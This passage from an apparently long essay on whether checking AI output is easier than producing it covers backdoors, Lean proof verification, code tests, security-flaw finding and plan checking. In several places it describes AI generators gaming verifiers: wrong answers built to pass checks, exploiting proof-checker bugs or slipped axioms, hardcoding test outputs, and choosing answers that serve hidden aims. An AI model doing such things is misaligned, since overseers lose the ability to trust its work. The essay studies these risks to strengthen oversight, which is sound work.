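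The method needs the correct answers to follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when those answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a family of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender can directly test anything they assume about the model. Correct loan decisions might come close to such a pattern, but there is no comparable theorem for writing code or giving research advice.

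Defenders can also control how the model is made. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors suggests that the customer could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This would rule out tampering with the randomness, but producing the proof would take much more work than the training. The approach would help only if the customer already knew which procedure to use, and many customers pay the trainer for that knowledge.

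### Can a wrong answer be built to pass?

Rechecking a sample of accepted answers can reveal errors that a generator produces by chance while searching, but it may miss an error designed to pass the recheck too. An overseer can look for designed errors by giving a separate team full knowledge of the verifier and asking it to build a wrong answer that passes. If the team succeeds, the verifier is unsafe against an adversary of similar skill. If the team fails, this is only limited reassurance, because a more capable system might succeed.

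The team should also try to produce harmful answers that meet every stated requirement. AISI describes this risk for tasks such as research advice, where many answers may look equally good and an AI system could choose one that serves some other aim.

The overseer is in a much stronger position if the acceptance rules exclude every wrong answer, as the rule about fixed loops does for programs that must halt. If no such rule exists, the fourth question to ask about an oversight task is whether someone who knows how the verifier works could build a wrong answer that it accepts.

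## Proof checking

Formal proofs come close to an overseer's ideal, in which the acceptance rules exclude every wrong answer. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines, A and "A implies this statement". Proof assistants are programs that check such arguments. Lean, the most popular among mathematicians, uses a richer logic on the same principle. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

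### Judging an unfinished proof

Checking a finished proof takes polynomial time, because a computer only has to compare each line with the earlier ones, as Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Lean can check the steps of an unfinished proof in the same way, but this only shows that the steps contain no mistakes, not that they can lead to the theorem.

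Suppose a proof can use four facts about a whole number n:

- A: n is divisible by 6.
- A ⇒ B: if n is divisible by 6, it is divisible by 3.
- A ⇒ C: if n is divisible by 6, it is even.
- C ⇒ D: if n is even, n² is even.

The task is to prove D in at most five lines. The table compares a proof checker with a decider that determines whether the lines written so far can still lead to D within the limit.

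| Line | Candidate | Is the step valid? | Can the proof still reach D in five lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | yes |
| 2 | A ⇒ B | yes | no |
| 2 | A ⇒ C | yes | yes |
| 3 | D | no | no |
| 3 | C | yes | yes |
| 4 | A ⇒ B | yes | no |
| 4 | C ⇒ D | yes | yes |
| 5 | D | yes | yes |

Someone who keeps only the candidates with "yes" in the last column will write a correct proof without understanding it. With the checker alone, they could also waste a line on A ⇒ B. Real mathematics has very many possible lines, so it is better to build the proof symbol by symbol. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, a proof of 10,000 symbols takes at most a million questions.

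The decider answers a version of a question that the logician Kurt Gödel put to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. If the number of steps grew only like n or n², he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, Buss (1995) proved that this problem is NP-complete, even for the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". An efficient decider could therefore also determine whether an unfinished proof has a short enough completion, which would make finding proofs easy. Lean is not such a decider, so having it does not enable an overseer to produce proofs.

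Gödel thought it quite possible that such a fast machine exists. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, argued that it does not, because mathematical discovery is hard even for people and machines working together. That premise looks weaker after the AI proofs of 2026, but they show only that machines can find some hard proofs, whereas Gödel's machine would have to be right about every statement.

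Without a limit on length, no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. A program can list all proofs one by one and will eventually reach any provable statement, but, as *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) points out, nobody can tell in advance when or whether a given statement will appear. In Hilbert's kind of proof, knowing whether a statement is provable would not help with choosing the next line. Extra lines do no harm when there is no limit, so if the statement is provable, every valid beginning can be extended to a proof of it. People who use Lean often work backwards instead, replacing the theorem with simpler goals, and a bad choice can leave them with a false goal that they can never prove.

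### How AI systems use a checker to find proofs

No algorithm can decide whether any given statement has a proof, so AI provers rely on guesses learned from existing proofs. A model proposes steps or whole proofs, the proof checker Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the program continues from the rest. Developers can then train the model to produce successful proofs more often. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* describes such a prover as a search with a budget and a probability of success. In 2020, a language model guiding such a search contributed new proofs to Metamath, an older library of formal mathematics.

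Since the prover can keep sampling until a proof passes, even a very low success rate is useful. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 50,000 independent attempts have a 99% chance of including a valid proof.

People learn very little when a prover fails, because a prover that reaches its search limit might have found a proof on the next attempt. By contrast, the machine Gödel imagined could show that a statement has no proof up to some enormous length, and mathematicians could then reasonably give up on proving it.

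Translating a known proof into Lean is easier than discovering one, because the model can follow the human argument. Until recently, translation was also slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and 13 million lines.

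### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

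The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. The central check needed little computing. According to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an independently written checker called nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

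On 25 November, Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found that the shorter version proved exactly the same theorems and passed every check.

People can therefore check a proof that they could not have produced and do not yet understand. Even Alpöge still had to master much of the mathematics around his proof. Rubinstein, a number theorist, wrote a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version of the guide has 265 pages and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

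The gap was this wide only because the producer supplied the proof in a machine-checkable form. If Alpöge had released the 250,000 pages instead, a referee reading ten pages an hour would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years.

That day, according to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page informal draft proof of the same hypothesis, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours. Those reports gave reasons to doubt the proof, but if the readers had reported nothing, nobody would have concluded that it was correct.

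In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such results but would not say he knows they are true until he has studied the proofs himself. This is a fair point about understanding, but a check that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat is much stronger grounds for belief than an expert's word. Aaronson considers Lean certification a considerably higher standard than journals normally require.

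### Could a false proof pass?

Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks the steps, applies the same rules to every proof. It should therefore stay reliable on strange proofs found by search, although very large ones can exceed its limits. In Sutherland's log, one checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them only after he raised the limit. Older versions of two other checkers could not check the proof because they did not support one of its definitions. Such failures may delay the acceptance of a correct proof, but they don't cause a checker to accept a false one.

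If the kernel has no bugs, its false positive rate is zero, and no amount of searching will lead the generator to a wrong answer that passes. But if there is even one bug, a generator trained to satisfy Lean might discover it by chance and then use it to "prove" everything. Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have allowed false proofs. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, considers the objection that Lean's approval means little because there could be more such bugs. He thinks Lean code can still provide important evidence, but that people need to run some tests first if an AI system wrote it.

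An adversary could also attack without involving the kernel, by slipping an extra axiom or an altered definition into the 17 million lines, or by including code that interferes with the checking program. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against each of these. They exported the proof as inert data, so that no code in the original files could run during the check. Two programs compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement that relied only on Mathlib. Several checkers written in different programming languages then examined the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein and Sutherland both confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

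A false proof would have had to pass all these checkers. Different people wrote them, so the checkers are much less likely to share mistakes than several language models trained on similar text.

### Is the formal statement the intended one?

A checker can confirm only that the code proves the statement in the file. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

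That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is worse. If the statement accidentally required a, b and c to be equal as well as positive, it would be true and have a very short proof. Lean would accept the proof, and someone who didn't read the statement carefully might announce that Lean had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

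For the Riemann hypothesis, this was easy to rule out. The formal statement is a single short definition, which Loeffler and Stoll described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before the proof existed. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and the generator had no part in writing it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain everything the proof is meant to establish. The other 175,185 files only support it, so people can leave checking them to the machine.

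Other statements take much more work to read. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of definitions that someone would have to read to be sure the formal statement is right, and he had not met anyone who had checked the hardest of them. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. If the list left out a group, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But a definition that covered too many groups would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so people still need to read the definitions.

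A Lean file can also be correct but prove less than readers assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but an overseer who saw only that a paper came with code that compiles could still have wrongly concluded that the code proved the main theorem.

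### Is the theorem worth having?

A proof checker accepts worthless theorems as readily as important ones. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked equation that features Euler's identity, the golden ratio and the zeta function. Each of the two terms on its left side equals 1, so the equation reduces to 1 + 1 = 2.

In one model, only some valid statements are valuable. The generator has a perfect checker and receives examples of valuable statements, which represent the existing literature. Its task is to produce the valuable statements that the literature doesn't contain.

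Li and colleagues prove that the checker does not help the generator learn which valid statements are valuable. For instance, the checker would give the same answers whether mathematicians valued theorems about primes or theorems about knots, so the generator can learn which they value only from examples. The checker does let the generator cover every valuable statement without asserting anything false, by outputting all the valid ones, but the output will then include endless trivia.

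The amount of trivia necessary has been calculated for one family of cases. Suppose the literature contains a share α of the valuable statements. A generator that produces only finitely many trivial statements can guarantee covering at most α/2 of the valuable ones, while one that never stops producing trivia can guarantee 1 − α/2. If α is 40%, the figures are 20% and 80%. The trivia can still be rare, with as few as 1,000 trivial statements among the first million.

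These guarantees concern an endless run against an adversary who chooses what counts as valuable and which examples the generator sees. They do not predict how much trivia a real system will produce. The argument about the checker's answers applies more widely, because it requires only a checker that tests validity. An overseer who asks an AI system for important mathematics can use Lean to discard false results, but needs another way to find the important ones.

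### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, so a verifier has to judge whether each step is correct and sufficiently justified. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested how well language models do this. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models at the time. Human experts, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, marked 58% of the 1,860 steps as correct, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong.

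The labelling took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution, including several rounds of review. Gemini needed at most about 15 minutes to write a solution. For these proofs, people took longer to check a solution carefully than the model took to write it, even though the checkers had the official solutions.

Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to judge the steps. Weak verifiers failed mostly by approving almost every step. The published scores imply that Gemini accepted about 21% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56% and Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, about 90%. In one case, a proof made a general claim but established it for only one input, and a fairly strong open model approved the step.

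Letting a model reason for longer about each solution helped considerably, but a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by a small model made almost no difference. The mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes the same problem in his own work in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks what is wrong with it. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as conclusive because their errors are not independent.

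When the three leading models checked their own solutions, the share of steps they labelled correctly was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the generator. However, this test is easy for a verifier to pass. If 60% of the steps in a solution are right, a verifier that approves every step labels 60% correctly, which matches the generator. It does better than the generator if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. In the same study, models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better at verifying, so a much weaker verifier may not be enough.

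A model can be too lenient when it judges its own work. Gemini recognised 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. Self-preference may not fully explain this, because GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions.

Developers have nevertheless trained models to grade and improve their own proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, by training a verifier to identify flaws in written proofs and score them. It then trained a generator to write proofs and grade them, rewarding both good proofs and accurate grades. The generator could therefore earn more reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before submitting a proof. With a large computing budget, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics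 competition.

This kind of training discourages a generator from hiding flaws that the verifier can find. If both miss a flaw, the generator receives one reward for the bad proof and another for grading it highly. An overseer can catch such cases by asking for a Lean version of the proof, which a machine can check, and reading the formal statement to make sure it is the intended one.

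## Code review

A proof checker only has to determine whether each step follows the rules. A code reviewer may want to know whether a program passes a particular set of tests, meets a written specification on every input, or contains any security flaw. The gap in difficulty between writing the program and checking it differs for each of these questions.

A school might use this two-line function to work out how many eight-seat minibuses a trip needs:

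```
def buses(n):
    return (n + 7) // 8
```

Here n is the number of pupils, and // divides and rounds down. For 20 pupils, 27 divided by 8 rounds down to 3.

A test specifies one input and its expected output, such as 20 pupils and 3 buses. A computer can run many tests in moments, and the result is conclusive whether the program passes or fails.

A specification covers every input. For this function, it might require that every pupil has a seat and there are no unnecessary buses, however many pupils there are, including zero. The function meets that specification.

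Code that meets its specification may still have a security flaw. Suppose a function calculates how many buses a group of pupils needs. If someone enters −20 pupils and the function returns −2 buses, a booking system might pay a refund for them. The specification doesn't mention negative numbers because nobody thought of them. To be sure that code has no flaws, a reviewer has to consider every input, as well as rules that nobody has written down.

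### A failing input is a witness

If the programmer had written n // 8 instead, a single input would prove the function wrong. It returns 2 buses for 20 pupils, which leaves four without a seat, and anyone can confirm this by running it. A million successful runs would not prove a function right, because it could still fail on an input nobody tried. A short argument covers every input of the correct version, since adding 7 rounds any part-filled bus up to a whole one. But no method can find such an argument for every correct program, for much the same reason that no program can determine for every program whether it halts.

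Whether a program fails on some input is a question in NP, with the failing input as the witness, if the inputs have a limited length, the program is fast and the specification is quick to check. If no input fails, the overseer may have no short evidence of that to check.

Even a crash proves there is a bug in the code only if the test uses the code properly. Developers find many crashes by fuzzing, in which a small test program called a driver runs the code on huge numbers of random inputs. According to *FalseCrashReducer* (2025), drivers written by language models often cause false crashes, especially in functions that need highly structured input. For example, if a function requires a non-empty list and crashes because the driver gives it an empty one, the fault is in the driver. The bug-finding project described in FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* therefore reports a crash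 only if it also happens outside the driver, for instance in the library's own command-line tool.

### From failing inputs to a program

Counterexample-guided synthesis builds a generator from a verifier that returns failing inputs. The generator proposes a program, and the verifier looks for an input on which the program fails. The generator then proposes a program that is correct on every input returned so far. They repeat this until the verifier finds no failure.

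Suppose the programmer knows that the minibus function has the form (n + c) // 8 but doesn't know the constant c, which could be anything from 0 to 99. The verifier checks the function's output against the specification for every n from 0 to 1,000.

| Round | Constant proposed | Failing input | What this input requires | Constants left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 pupil gets no bus | c is between 7 and 14 | 8 |
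| 2 | 10 | 8 pupils get two buses | c is at most 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | none | nothing more | 1 |

Two failing inputs eliminated 99 of the 100 constants. If the verifier had only been able to accept or reject, each rejection would have ruled out only one constant.

The loop always ends here, because each round eliminates at least the constant just proposed. With infinitely many candidates, it might never end. If the verifier finds no failing input, the program is correct on every input the verifier covers. If the generator runs out of candidates, no program of that form is correct. The generator would run out with the form n // c, for example. One pupil needs one bus, so c must be 1, but then eight pupils would get eight buses.

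Some failing inputs reveal much less than others. Suppose a function should accept only a secret number s, and each attempt at writing it has the form n == c, where n is the input and c is a guess at s. A wrong attempt fails on two inputs, because it rejects s and accepts c. A verifier that returns s as the failing input reveals the answer, while one that returns c rules out only that guess.

A verifier that always finds a failing input when one exists must solve a problem at least as hard as satisfiability. For any logical formula, a programmer can write a short program that reads a setting of the variables and prints "yes" if it satisfies the formula. If the specification is that the program never prints "yes", the failing inputs are exactly the settings that satisfy the formula. Trying every input also quickly becomes impractical. Testing a function of one 64-bit number this way would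 take almost 600 years at a billion tries per second.

The generator also has to search for a next program that fits all the inputs collected so far. For a short function with a few unknown parts, an ordinary search program can do this, so anyone who has the verifier can produce the function. For longer programs, the generator may need to be a language model. Coding agents already work roughly this way when they run tests, read the failures and revise the code.

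### Does the code pass these tests?

In practice, the verifier is often a fixed list of tests. If the list covers only 8 and 16 pupils, the program passes when the loop stops at any constant from 0 to 7, and seven of those eight constants are wrong. A generator with access to the tests could even store the expected outputs in a table and give wrong answers for every other input. A wrong program that passes a fixed list once will pass it every time, and training makes this kind of error more common.

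The value of a passing result also depends on who wrote the tests. According to *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), developers rarely write tests before asking an AI tool for code, so the tool writes both. If it wrongly assumes that the school wants to round down, it may write `n // 8` and a test that expects 2 buses for 20 pupils. The code then passes, so the user has to check the tests as well as the code.

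Writing good tests also seems to be harder for models than judging programs. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models judged whether Python programs were correct and wrote test suites for the same tasks. A stricter set of tests determined which programs were really correct. As judges, the models had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, where 1 means accepting all the correct programs and no others. But their test suites accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, because the tests included requirements that the task never stated.

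The comparison is somewhat unequal, since a test suite has to be right about every program, while a judge considers one at a time. Suppose a model works out each expected output correctly 90% of the time. A suite of ten tests then has only a 35% chance of containing no mistakes, and a single mistake makes it reject every correct program. Chen and colleagues found that the models chose revealing inputs but miscalculated the outputs. After the researchers replaced the wrong outputs with a reference program's, the suites still caught 94% of wrong programs.

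Most of the models in this study were fairly small, and they wrote each test suite in one go without reasoning first. Reasoning cut the difference between judging and test-writing from 0.27 to 0.10 for a Claude Opus model but did not help GPT-5.1.

A simpler safeguard is to discard any suite that rejects a program known to be correct. This reduced the rejection rate for correct programs to 5% or less, but left only 5% to 39% of the suites. Both remedies need a correct program to start with, so they suit an overseer who wants a faster version of existing software but don't help with a task that nobody has done yet.

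The gap is large when verification only means checking that code passes given tests, because running the tests takes little effort however hard the program was to write. Tests usually can't guide the generator partway through, since a half-written program may fail all of them even if it is on the right track. They also can't stop the generator from exploiting whatever they don't cover. An overseer can reduce that risk by having someone other than the generator write the tests and by hiding some of them from the generator.

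### Does it meet the specification on every input?

One way to answer this question is to read the code and compare it with the specification. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well models do this. They made 500 changes to existing software, five in each of 100 tasks. Every change contradicted the documentation, but the software still passed all its existing tests. In one example, a program counted answers with a similar meaning when it should have counted only exact matches.

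Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, then looked for the changes. Their scores on three measures of how well they identified the changes and the evidence for them ranged from 0.125 to 0.69, out of a possible 1. A program that sorted the code into separate behaviours and matched these with passages in the documentation raised most scores, but the highest was only 0.73. Human reviewers had the easier task of confirming the 500 changes by checking written explanations of them and the evidence, and they reached agreement on 468.

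A formal proof can cover every input, but until recently few projects could spare the labor to write one. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a C compiler, took about three person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to greatly reduce the labor of writing proofs, with a proof checker to reject the invalid ones.

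Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into statements about all inputs below a certain size. Claude wrote proofs of these statements, and Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

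Claude wrote proofs for 239 fuzz tests in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each test, it proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). For a program of 18,000 machine instructions, the proof ran to about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

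These guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faulty hardware or parts of a library that the fuzz tests never reach. Most importantly, a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The faulty minibus function n // 8 would pass, and so would a program that ignored its input and stopped immediately.

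The project could cover so many libraries partly because "does not crash" means almost the same thing for all of them, and the existing tests supplied the rest of the specification. Describing what a program should do can take much more work. The project could use a published standard for the Linux kernel's compression code, but the interpreter it produced for part of the Python language required a precise account of what each construct in that part means. Writing such an account is a large part of designing an interpreter. The project then ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results differed for 0.05% of them, or about 850, all because of known edge cases. Even with a proof, the developers needed testing to find out whether the interpreter behaved like the Python people use.

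For some software, writing the specification takes as much work as writing the code. A specification for a sorting function only has to say that the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. But a specification for a booking website would have to describe every screen, price and refund rule, and the people writing it could make the same mistakes as the programmers.

The cryptography company Succinct had a similar experience when it used Claude to formalise a paper. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, this can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean, but Succinct still found it much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also argue in *The proof is in the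 spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the right specification and assumptions.

Reviewers of a specification are likely to overlook what is missing. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can point to an item that doesn't belong, but they have to think of a missing item themselves to notice it. The missing rule about negative numbers in the minibus specification is an error of this kind.

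The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. *Who watches the watchers* fuzzed a formally verified compression program and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which runs Lean programs and was not covered by the proof.

When code has a formal specification and the generator supplies a proof that the code meets it, the generator-verifier gap is as large as in mathematics. An adversary's best chance is then to exploit flaws in the specification or in the proof's assumptions. When the specification is in ordinary language, the overseer depends on reviewers who miss many deviations from it, so the gap is much smaller and a search could find code that exploits their mistakes.

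### Does it contain any security flaw?

AI models have become much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, and that in 2026 they found over 85%.

A model's failure to find a bug can be weak evidence that none exists, as an internal test at Anthropic shows. Each model made one attempt to crash open-source software at each of about 7,000 entry points. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at fewer than 300 of them. A later model, Mythos Preview, caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories alone and took complete control of the program on ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 must therefore have missed a possible crash at about 300 or more entry points. Mythos Preview may have missed others, which can't be counted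 until someone finds them.

Many flaws never cause a crash. For example, an online shop might let any customer read other people's invoices by changing a number in the web address. Only someone who knows that invoices are private would recognise the problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Automated tools rarely detect such bugs. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. An input can demonstrate such a bug only once people agree on the rule it breaks.

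Open-source maintainers don't always accept the flaws that models report. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck examined the results of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic gives a true positive rate of 94.2%, but KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic's definition also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as true positives. The rate therefore doesn't show how accurate unreviewed reports are, and Anthropic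 now sends those to projects that ask for them.

Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. On 2 November, Anthropic had 37,966 findings, of which its public ledger listed 7,349. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by VulnCheck that excludes duplicates and withdrawn findings. Of the 5,276 flaws in that count, 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had not yet reported the other 193. KIberblick found a higher figure on Anthropic's own dashboard, where maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws reported to them, or about 12%. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

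The backlog is partly due to a shortage of people. By October, Anthropic's reviewers had examined only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and maintainers have limited time too. But repairing a flaw is also harder than demonstrating one, because a single bad input proves that a flaw exists, while a good repair has to block every input that exploits it and leave the program's other behaviour unchanged.

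In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this by having ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious real flaws under varying instructions. Few of the patches fully succeeded. The patches often blocked only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Some also changed how the software behaved. An overseer who reruns the original attack would accept many of these patches, because that attack no longer works.

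*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* argues that fixing a reported bug removes only one instance of a problem, and that defenders should instead work out the unwritten rules behind the problem. Once someone writes down such a rule, reviewers can check it on every input, as the library project did for crashes. For example, the rule about private invoices would cover every web address in the shop.

It makes sense to reward AI systems for flaws they can demonstrate, because an overseer can usually run the attack. Rewarding reports that the code has no flaws would encourage systems to stop looking. Better critics will miss fewer flaws, but some backdoors are impossible for any efficient critic to find. An overseer therefore can't assume that checking whether code has any security flaw is easier than writing the code. They can ask for proof that the code is free of particular kinds of flaw, and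 limit the damage that the remaining kinds could do.

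## Evaluating plans

Judging a plan means working out what its actions would do, since nobody has taken them yet, whereas a proof or a program is already complete when someone reviews it. This is simplest in classical planning, where someone has written down every possible action, the facts that must hold before it, and the facts it makes true or false. A checker can then simulate the plan. For each action in order, it tests whether the action is possible and updates the list of facts, and at the end it tests whether the goal holds. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) note in *ACPBench Hard* that this work is at most proportional to the number of actions in the plan times the number of facts.

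### Why finding a plan is harder

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Its hardest problems, called PSPACE-complete, are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and theorists expect them to be harder.

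The extra difficulty comes from very long plans. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of n discs from one peg to another takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. With 60 discs, that is more than 10^18. The puzzle takes a few lines to describe and each move takes an instant to check, but nobody could check the whole solution. Deciding whether a long plan exists still takes surprisingly little memory. To check whether one situation can lead to another within 1,000 steps, a program can try every possible halfway point and check whether each half can be done in 500 steps, splitting those halves in the same way. It only has to store about ten halfway points at once.

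If plans can have only a polynomial number of steps, a plan is short enough to serve as a witness, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. Bylander shows that this problem can still be NP-complete, even when actions can make facts true but never false. With such actions, no plan needs more steps than there are facts.

### From a decider to a plan

Suppose a decider can tell whether the goal is reachable from a given situation within k steps. If the answer is yes, the searcher tries possible first actions until the decider confirms that the goal is reachable from the resulting situation within k − 1 steps. The searcher keeps that action, then repeats the process from the new situation with k − 2, and so on.

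Suppose there are three blocks, with C on A, and A and B on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each step moves one block with nothing on top of it, either to the table or onto another such block. The decider has confirmed that three steps are enough.

| Step | Move tried | Steps left afterwards | Is the goal still reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B onto C | 2 | no |
| 1 | C onto B | 2 | no |
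| 1 | C onto the table | 2 | yes |
| 2 | A onto B | 1 | no |
| 2 | B onto C | 1 | yes |
| 3 | A onto B | 0 | yes |

Two of the rejected moves, putting B on C in step 1 and putting A on B in step 2, would each put two blocks in the right order, but a later move would have to separate them. A checker that looked only for illegal moves would allow both.

Producing a plan of 20 steps, with 30 possible actions at each step, takes at most 20 × 30 = 600 questions after the first one, by the same count as for text with a prefix verifier.

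The searcher needs the limit on steps because every move in this puzzle is reversible, so the goal stays reachable whatever they do. Without the limit, the decider would approve every move, and the searcher could keep moving C to the table and back onto A forever. With the limit, each approved move brings the end one step closer.

Binary search on k also gives the length of the shortest plan. In block-stacking problems, only the shortest plan is hard to find. Bylander points out that anyone can produce a longer one by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up.

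In classical planning, a single step is usually harder to judge than a whole plan. Kokel and colleagues explain that checking whether one action brings the goal a step closer is PSPACE-complete, and that repeatedly finding such actions would produce an optimal plan.

For the 60-disc puzzle, a decider would quickly give the next move, but writing out the whole plan would still take more than 10^18 steps. A planner could instead describe the moves with a short program that contains loops, but such a plan can be as hard to check as to find. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* proves that evaluating a looping plan and deciding whether a successful one exists are both PSPACE-complete.

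### How well language models judge plans

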